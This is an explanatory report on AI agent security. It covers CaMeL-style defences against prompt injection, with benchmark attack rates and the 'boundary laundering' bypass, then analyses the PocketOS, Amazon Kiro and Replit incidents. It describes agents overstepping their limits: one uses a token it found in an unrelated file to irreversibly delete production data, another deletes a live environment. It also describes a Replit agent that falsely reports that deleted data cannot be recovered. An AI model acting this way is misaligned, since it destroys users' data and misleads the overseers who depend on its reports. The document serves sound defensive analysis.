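The planted text enters when the first line runs, and only the quarantined model reads it. The text can make the summary false, but it can't add a line that opens a private repository, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the issues were fetched. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that untrusted data may influence which planned branch the program takes but cannot create new branches.

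A fixed plan is not enough protection when the task needs a value from an untrusted source. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in a client's latest email. The plan is correct, but an attacker who can plant text in the client's email can change the address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the tags follow the value through each step of the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the inputs and their tags to a policy, which is a small Python function that allows or denies the call. If the attacker is not among the contract's permitted readers, a suitable policy denies the call.

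Microsoft's description of its own labels gives an example of how lists of permitted readers combine. Alex's agent is answering his email. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has asked about sales. A reply that draws on both messages may go only to people who could read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore cannot send it to Marco without asking. The example involves no attacker, which shows that the method can also catch accidental disclosures.

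### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software, and 35 attacker goals that the testers plant in tool results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original result as eliminating nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a variant in which one agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to two to four specialised agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each defence. They set no policies, so the figures measure only the separation of plan from data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

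| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. One agent took text from a web page or database and put it into a plain-language request to a second agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the second planner cannot read.

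Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL. Flash Lite's low figure probably has another cause, since it completed only about a quarter of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that better training will make CaMeL unnecessary. The benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of someone who adapts to the target, and participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model included.

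CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches in its program.

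Agents complete fewer tasks when policies are enforced. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. The agents completed 32 and 34 of 48 attempts without policies, and 18 each with them. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with policies on, but few deployers would accept an assistant that fails at more than half of its work.

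### What CaMeL cannot stop

An attacker can still falsify what the user reads, since the quarantined model may produce a misleading summary. The defence is also weak when the user asks the agent to obey a document. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and pay the bill it describes, but the attacker has replaced the bill. The same kind of failure occurred in the original CaMeL evaluation, which treated it as outside the system's scope. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of the whole approach, because telling a false bill from a real one requires judging what the text means.

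They also found leaks in the tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. A later step can then send an email whenever "rich" is true. The tags therefore don't guarantee protection, though this leak is probably less dangerous than an ordinary injection, because the planner never sees an outsider's text and so an outsider can't write such a program.

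CaMeL does little to stop a model from misinterpreting a trusted request. Dana's "clear my Thursday afternoon" came from the user, and a privileged model could write a secure plan that deletes her client meeting. CaMeL might have helped more in Yue's case. A program written at the outset from her instruction would not have depended on a summary of the conversation, so compaction could not have removed the pause for approval, provided the planner had included it.

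CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check for that. Before any tool runs, it turns the plan into a model of every path the program might take and tests those paths against rules about the order of actions. One of their rules requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network, and "no deletion before the user agrees" would have the same form. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that broke it and the planner tries again.

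### Randori, a successor with proofs

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own programming language, LLMbda, is probably the strongest successor so far. Multi-CaMeL has the cleaner benchmark score, but it runs on an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter and inherits the leak through skipped branches. Computer-checked proofs about the LLMbda interpreter that calls the model show that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. The proofs cover any program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run.

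Plans often contain errors, and an agent that repairs its plan after reading real data exposes its planning to untrusted text. Randori has the agent test and correct its plan in an artificial copy of the environment, where every response is trustworthy, before running the finished plan in the real one.

Some tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, require trusting outside text. For these, the planner may write an explicit endorsement into the program that allows a particular untrusted value to go to a sensitive tool. It must do this before it sees the value. An endorsement may let a false payment through, but the proofs establish that it cannot expose secrets.

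Garby and colleagues tested three models on 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each, repeating every combination three times, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on the task with the replaced bill. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the plan never contained the call the attacker needed, so much of the protection came from separating planning from reading. Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. With Qwen3.7-plus, forbidding endorsements reduced the number of completed attempts from 36 to 30.

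These results come from a single suite of simulated banking tools, and the proofs assume that whoever writes the tool library labels the sources correctly. A deployer who mislabels strangers' text as trusted would lose the protection against planted instructions and would be solely responsible for that loss.

Endorsements would also help an investigator. In the GitHub demonstration, no line of code or setting recorded a decision to trust the stranger's issue. A Randori plan records which value the planner chose to trust and for what purpose, but showing that the user agreed would require something like a signed record of authorisation.

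## An agent that found its own credential: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, deleted the company's live customer data without any attacker being involved. Unlike the agent in the GitHub demonstration, which misused a credential that its user had given it, this agent used an access token that it had found in a file unrelated to its task.

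PocketOS was both the user and the deployer. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant from a company of the same name, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the data and carried out the deletion.

### Nine seconds

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage on Railway, and then looked for a token that would let it do so.

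The agent used the token it found to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the service. The request contained the token, an operation name (volumeDelete) and a volume identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data (the live records that customers depend on). Railway had stored its backups of the volume in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. Crane says this took nine seconds and left him with a three-month-old copy of the data.

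The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a production volume's identifier ended up in a staging task. PocketOS's own setup was part of the cause if the two environments shared a volume, but more of the error was the model's if it picked the wrong volume from a list.

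### The date and the outage

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, the date given by both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database. Crane posted his account on Saturday the 25th, wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and referred to 23 April as the day before the deletion. Some reports misdate it, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026".

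The "30 hours" in many headlines is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. It isn't the length of the outage. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again on the old copy, without the last three months of data. The rest came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday, which may just be a difference in time zones.)

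Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane says he wrote to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than a day later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. If both accounts are right, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for Railway to restore the data from a copy that already existed.

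That copy was one of the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. Crane had good reason to think everything was gone, because according to Railway's documentation, it was.

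### A credential nobody granted

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a site. It was an account token, the broadest kind Railway issues, and allowed anyone using it to do anything its owner could do across the account.

Cooper's statement to ABC News describes a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but nobody at PocketOS had given the agent that token. Railway uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Railway could check that the token was valid, but it could not tell from the token whether Crane had meant this agent to have it.

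A deployer's list of tools does not limit what an agent can do if one of them is a terminal, which can run almost any command. PocketOS had not given its agent a tool for deleting Railway volumes, but the agent put one together from a terminal, an internet connection and a token. Someone reviewing the tools and credentials that PocketOS meant the agent to have would have found no sign that it could delete production data. Least privilege therefore has to cover every credential in the files an agent can open, including forgotten ones.

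Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead. The server uses short-lived tokens that aren't kept on disk, limits the agent to projects the user selects, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" this way, but that is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. It could still call the API directly if it had a terminal and somebody had left an old token in a file, so the deployer also has to find and revoke old tokens.

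Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. That is an overstatement, because a project token works in only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab says "the right scope existed", but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

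His claim is also doubtful. Custom domains usually belong to a live site, so a project token for this job would probably have been a production token. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, but Railway's *Public API* describes no way to limit a project token to particular operations. The agent might well have deleted the same volume with one. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, a system in which a user approves what an application may do, but it intends these for outside applications.

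He also says that Railway gave no warning when he created the token. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already stated that a token tied to a personal account could access all of the owner's resources and that customers should not share it. Both can be true, because a customer can create a token without seeing the warning in the reference.

### A safeguard on the dashboard only

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate.

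Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer accidentally deleted the wrong volume, which contained production data, with the same API call while trying to fix a storage conflict. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent. The reply did not mention disaster backups. The customer described the mistake as their own and did not mention an agent, which is slight evidence against the claim in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) that "A human hesitates before a bad command."

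Cooper called the deletion call a "legacy endpoint", but in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still included volume deletion among its examples for customers and stated that deletion was permanent.

Crane wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. A prompt to type "DELETE" probably wouldn't have stopped an agent that had already decided to delete the volume. Railway chose a delay instead. Since the week after the incident, API deletions have become final only after 48 hours, and Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups. A delay suits the automated scripts that many customers run with nobody present to approve a deletion. It probably wouldn't have prevented an interruption that Friday, but Crane could have ended the interruption himself once he noticed it.

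The location of the backups was also public. Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane himself quotes. Well before the incident, tlonny had asked Railway about this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, after wiping test volumes often enough to worry about wiping a production volume by accident. In a later guide, Railway tells customers that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that they need a separate export for that.

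### What each company contributed

When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. The defences listed for those two companies are therefore hypothetical, while the rest draw on what Crane and Railway have argued.

| Party | Contribution | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left an account-wide token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside the volume | It created the token for a harmless job, wrote safety rules for the agent and set it to work in staging |
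| Cursor | Supplied the software that ran the command, while advertising protection against destructive actions | The command was a web request with a valid token, and Cursor did not put the token there |
| Anthropic | Trained a model that chose an irreversible step nobody had requested | It controlled neither the token nor the API, and a token does not display its own scope |
| Railway | Made the broadest token the easiest to create, deleted data at once through the API, and was slow to find its own copy | It carried out a valid request as documented, had narrower tokens, and did recover the data |

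Crane bases his case against Cursor partly on its marketing. He quotes documentation in which Cursor promises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that could destroy production environments. He also points out that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. But he doesn't say in his post whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. If it had, PocketOS was in much the same position as the administrator who switched off the confirmation prompt in Dana's office.

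The written rules are also weaker evidence than Crane suggests. The rule the agent quoted to him prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A careful engineer would have understood the point of the rule and applied it to the volume too. But a rule in a prompt only influences the model, and Crane concludes that the services an agent calls have to enforce the limits.

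Anthropic's defence is good on the token's permissions, because the model couldn't have told from the token how far they reached. The defence is weaker on the decision to delete storage. Even without knowing the permissions, the model could have seen that deletion was a drastic answer to a credential problem, and it could have stopped and asked.

Railway probably bears the most responsibility. It had set a standard of care with its own dashboard and knew by 13 April that its API fell below it. According to Crane, on 23 April it was promoting its MCP server to people who use coding agents. PocketOS's carelessness was more ordinary, and it has a decent excuse about the token. Its excuse for the backups is weaker, since the caveat was in the documentation and a copy kept elsewhere would have spared its customers most of the weekend's disruption.

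### Degree of responsibility

Lawyers and philosophers usually treat causation as all or nothing. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to measure it by degree. It starts from the ordinary test that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so by this test nobody's vote was a cause.

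Chockler and Halpern allow other facts to change first. A factor counts as a cause if, after some set of other changes, the outcome would depend on it. (Those changes must not be enough to alter the outcome by themselves.) The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

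In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5, before any one vote decided the result. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the real count was 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so their *k* is 0 and they each score 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with the legal test of causation that Porter and colleagues use.

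On the reported facts, three factors in the PocketOS deletion each score 1:

- **The agent's choice.** If it had stopped and asked, the volume would have survived.
- **The token's breadth.** If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the request.
- **The missing confirmation.** If the API had required approval from a person, the deletion would have waited for Crane, who would have said no.

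Each score depends on the alternative it is measured against. A token limited to the production environment, or a confirmation that the agent could complete itself, might have made no difference. The scores also depend on how one describes the outcome. The location of the backups scores 0 if the outcome is the deletion of the volume, which would have happened anyway. It scores 1 if the outcome is a weekend without three months of bookings, and so does Railway's slowness in finding its off-site copy.

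Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure how well a system tolerates faults, and it works well here. The outcome to consider is the data's survival on an ordinary day. Before 24 April, once the agent had access to the token, the data survived only because the agent did not delete it, so its restraint scored 1. If PocketOS had used a domain-only token and Railway had required a person's approval, either measure alone would have protected the data. Both would have had to fail before the data's survival depended on the agent, so its restraint would have scored 1/3. An engineer who wants a robust system should try to lower that score.

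### Why the scores cannot divide a bill

Suppose the deletion cost PocketOS and its customers $90,000 (an invented figure). The three scores add up to 3, so if each were a share of the loss, the shares would total $270,000. In the election examples, the scores add up to 11/6 for the 11–0 vote and 6 for the 6–5 vote.

Dividing each score by the total would give three shares of $30,000, but each share would belong to a factor, not a company. Railway and PocketOS were both partly responsible for the token's breadth. No company is obviously the one to pay for the agent's choice, so somebody would have to assign that share to Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS on other grounds. The number of factors is also arbitrary. PocketOS could increase Railway's share by listing Railway's slow response and the location of the backups as separate items, even though Railway's conduct would be the same.

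Carelessness can even lower a score. Suppose PocketOS had left a second account-wide token in another file, and the agent would have tried it if the first had failed. In a simple model of that case, narrowing the first token would have saved the data only if someone had also removed the second, so the first token's breadth would score 1/2 instead of 1.

Chockler and Halpern are open about these limits and remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They suggest adding weights, so that a person who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch bears more responsibility for its collapse than one who dumps 100. The weighted score divides a factor's own weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other changes needed. This would not help PocketOS. No other changes were needed, so each factor's weight is divided by itself and the result is always 1. (Their own porch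 has the same problem. It can bear 999 pounds, so it would have stood without either load, and both people should score 1, not the 1/2 that the paper gives them.)

They also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew. It is the average of the person's responsibility scores in the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. If one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none knows who, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one killed the prisoner.

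The calculation can also use what a person ought to have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has no blame relative to his actual beliefs, but may have a good deal relative to what a competent doctor would have believed. Crane's defence of the token is an argument about his actual beliefs, and Railway could answer it by citing the warning in its manual. Railway has a harder time claiming ignorance about the API after 13 April. Judging people by what they ought to have known is closer to how a court would reason, but these degrees of blame need not add up to 1 either, and somebody still has to decide what each company ought to have known.

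Comparative fault, which most US states apply in some form to negligence claims, divides a loss among the parties at fault. A judge or jury divides 100 percent of the fault among the parties, including the claimant, based on how far each fell short of reasonable care and how much its conduct contributed to the loss. The claimant cannot recover its own share, and in many states recovers nothing if that share reaches about half.

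If a jury assigned 40% of the $90,000 to PocketOS, 40% to Railway and 20% to Cursor, PocketOS could recover $54,000, of which $36,000 would be Railway's share and $18,000 Cursor's. These percentages are also invented, and real ones would depend on the evidence. If PocketOS were shown to have told Cursor to run every command without asking, PocketOS's percentage would rise, but the agent's choice, the token's breadth and the missing confirmation would each still score 1.

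A company can also end up paying more or less than its percentage. Under joint and several liability, which some states have restricted, a claimant may collect the whole recoverable sum from any one defendant. If Cursor could not pay, Railway might owe all $54,000. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but if one is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

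PocketOS would first need a valid claim. Contracts for cloud services often cap what the provider owes, and, separately, a statute may or may not cover a business's lost data. Crane wrote on the Saturday that he had contacted lawyers. Once the data was back, he posted that he had always loved Railway's service and wanted to work with the company to improve it.

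## An agent with its engineer's permissions: Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Kiro seems to have had all the permissions it needed from the start, whereas the agent at PocketOS had to look for a token before it could delete anything. The harm was small, but Amazon and its critics disagree about whether an agent's choice counts as the cause of an outage when an engineer's permissions allowed it.

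### Two accounts of the outage

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption that followed engineers letting Kiro make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This account comes from four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Other employees said it was the second recent disruption centred on an AI tool. The earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant.

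Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It had also given statements to several news outlets, including one in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

| Point | Unnamed employees and insiders | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | "User error" and a misconfigured role; AI involvement was a "coincidence" |
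| Scale | 13 hours | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of two mainland China regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second person's approval | Normal for such changes, but absent here | Made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Earlier incident | A second outage, involving Q Developer | No effect on a "customer facing AWS service" |

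The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not say how long the interruption lasted or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The claim that Kiro itself chose to delete it still relies on unnamed sources, but Amazon had written an internal postmortem and could have contradicted them.

Amazon's statements seem most contradictory about the earlier incident. The company told Rosner-Uddin that user error was the cause "in both instances", then wrote in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier disruption affected only internal systems.

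### How the agent got the permissions

On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. In April, AWS (2026) published security guidance for customers that describes how a coding assistant usually gets one. The assistant runs on a developer's computer and uses whichever credentials the developer has configured. According to AWS, developers often choose their own administrator credentials or even a role with access to production. Unless the company marks the agent's calls, they arrive under the same identity as the developer's. The guidance does not discuss the Kiro outage, but it fits the employees' description of AI tools as an extension of the operator.

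Two other controls might have stopped the deletion, one of which was Kiro's own prompt. Amazon says, including in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. So either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default. Broad permissions alone would not have switched off the prompt. A senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step.

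The other control was a second person's approval. Employees said that such changes normally needed it, but that the engineers in both incidents went ahead without it. The engineers may have broken a rule, or their role may have allowed them to make the changes without approval. The second explanation seems more likely, since Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added later. Before December, approval was probably a custom that no software enforced.

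This makes "user error" a rather loose description. If the role was misconfigured, whoever configured it also made an error, and that may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. An employer that pushes its staff to use agents has a role-responsibility to give those agents suitable permissions. Blaming the user protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, but responsibility stays within Amazon, which employed the engineer, built Kiro and ran Cost Explorer.

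### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argues that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Its own history supports this. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes an authorised employee who meant to remove a few servers from a billing system, mistyped one input and removed far more. S3, the storage service that much of AWS depends on, took more than four hours to recover. Ordinary software can do as much damage. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

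Amazon is right that anyone who held the role, or any script running under it, could have deleted the environment. But Amazon leaves out who chose to delete it. The employee in 2017 picked a suitable action and got the quantity wrong. If the Financial Times's sources are correct, Kiro picked the wrong action at Cost Explorer. An engineer could have made the same choice, but few would try to repair a live service by deleting its environment. Amazon's argument therefore shows that the outage was possible without an agent, but not that it was equally likely. Amazon says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

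It also leaves out how fast an agent can act. AWS warns customers that developers have broad permissions because they use judgement about what to delete and when, whereas an agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds. Neither account says how quickly Kiro worked, so speed may not have mattered in December. Speed did matter in 2017, when AWS concluded that, besides the typing error, its tool had removed too much capacity too quickly. AWS then slowed the tool down and blocked it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity.

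A similar dispute followed a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). This is a better explanation than "user error" alone because Amazon admits that its systems were also at fault. Amazon also denied that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

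### What a permission check establishes

A permission check compares an identity, an action and a resource with a list of rules. Here, the identity was the role, the action was deletion and the resource was the environment. Engineers routinely delete and recreate test environments, so a company can't simply forbid the action. Whether a deletion makes sense depends on the task, which is not part of the check. The harm in the GitHub demonstration required a combination of permitted calls, but here a single permitted action may have been enough.

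Even the narrower question of who could ever obtain a permission has no general solution. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents an access-control system as a table, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks the table for certain rights and, if they are present, changes it by adding or removing rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects.

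In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command puts it into a cell that did not already contain it, so Sam's grant is a leak, though a harmless one. Sam needs to know whether the right could spread further. In this system only a file's owner can grant rights to it, so Joe cannot pass his on. To represent the PocketOS deletion, the table would need one more command, which gives an agent the right to delete the volume if the agent can read the file that holds the token.

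Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every such system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, out of nothing but rights:

- Each subject represents one square of the tape, and a chain of ownership keeps the squares in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square. One subject also holds a right that represents the machine's current state.
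- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that tests for a state and a symbol and replaces them with new ones.

The right that represents the machine's final state can leak only if the machine eventually reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no procedure can determine for every access-control system whether a right will leak.

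Harrison and colleagues wrote that, despite this result, designers could still analyse restricted systems or individual cases. They gave a procedure for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but admitted that such systems were unrealistic. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that can be analysed in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, neither of which affects the main theorem.

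Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, go further and call it a "myth" that the question is undecidable for systems where owners control access to their own files. Their procedure for an early, influential scheme of this kind takes time proportional to the cube of the input's size, so doubling the input makes the analysis take about eight times as long.

A company can therefore choose a permission system simple enough to analyse, but the analysis would show only what could happen. Kiro could delete the environment without any right leaking, because the role already included the right to delete it. Even a perfect analysis would have produced the same result every day the role existed, though most of those days presumably passed without an outage.

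### Least privilege and its cost

If nobody can predict which permissions an agent will use, the obvious response is to give it fewer. The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. When choosing an agent's permissions, AWS recommends starting from the damage it could do outside its intended use as well as from what it is supposed to do. For instance, an agent that has to read stored files should be able to read them but not delete them.

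Setting permissions is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. An engineer can read a conventional program's code, list every call it makes and grant only the permissions those calls need, but an agent chooses its calls as it runs. It will get stuck if it needs a call that its permissions don't cover, but permissions broad enough to prevent this may also let it delete something important.

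A session policy can temporarily narrow a role for a single piece of work. The agent can then do only what both the role and the policy allow. If the role allows reading, changing and deleting, but the policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. Under that policy, Kiro could have diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, but an engineer would have had to carry it out. This would have made the outage much less likely, but also made Kiro much less useful.

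A rule that let agents delete only test environments would interfere less with the work, provided the work did not require deleting anything in production. AWS has also introduced a way to treat the agent and the engineer differently when they share a role. Its MCP servers label every call they pass on, so a company can deny deletion to the agent and still allow it to the engineer. The label is missing when an agent calls AWS directly from a terminal, as the PocketOS agent did with Railway. Agents also tend to accumulate permissions, because developers grant more as an agent gains tools and seldom revoke the old ones.

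### Whom people blame

Amazon's "user error" explanation may also conflict with how most people assign responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from the UK and the US. In four of them, participants read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. In the other, a person did the hacking after an AI gave the instructions. All participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

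One experiment with about 160 people varied the AI's autonomy. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. They were similar when the AI chose the goal as well (48 and 78). Participants seem to have cared mostly about who chose the means.

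Another experiment split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which obtained the account credentials and made the transfers. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and analysed 80 answers for each version of the story.

| Party | Cause, user specified hacking | Blame, user specified hacking | Cause, user asked only for money | Blame, user asked only for money |
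|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human user | 89 | 93 | 25 | 28 |
| Language model | 52 | 48 | 69 | 70 |
| Agentic tool | 57 | 50 | 78 | 79 |

When the user asked only for money, participants rated the tool significantly higher than the model on both measures, even though the model had planned the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because the tool was closer to the harm. One party's rating could rise without another's falling, because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

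The Kiro outage resembles the version in which the user asked only for money, since the engineers wanted a problem fixed and the agent reportedly chose the deletion. Many people would probably name Kiro as the main cause. Amazon could still be right, because the user in the story had no reason to expect a crime, while an engineer who runs an agent under a powerful role has some duty to watch what it does. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot deserve blame, the 70 and 79 points must go to people or companies.

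The user's ratings also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. The user who asked only for money scored 51 for cause and 50 for blame when the AI was described as a single system, but 25 and 28 when it was split in two. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups of participants for separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. But the user's ratings also fell when the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, while the AI's barely changed. Describing the chain in more detail apparently makes the person at the start of it look less responsible, even when that person has made the same request.

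## An agent's false report of its own work: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe software in plain language and an agent writes and runs it. The app was for SaaStr, a community he runs for people who start software businesses. The agent deleted the app's database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had to rely on the agent's account of what had gone wrong, and part of that account was false. The agent told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he got it back the next day.

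Lemkin was the user. Replit supplied the agent, its tools and the database, so it was both the deployer and the tool provider. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### What the agent told him

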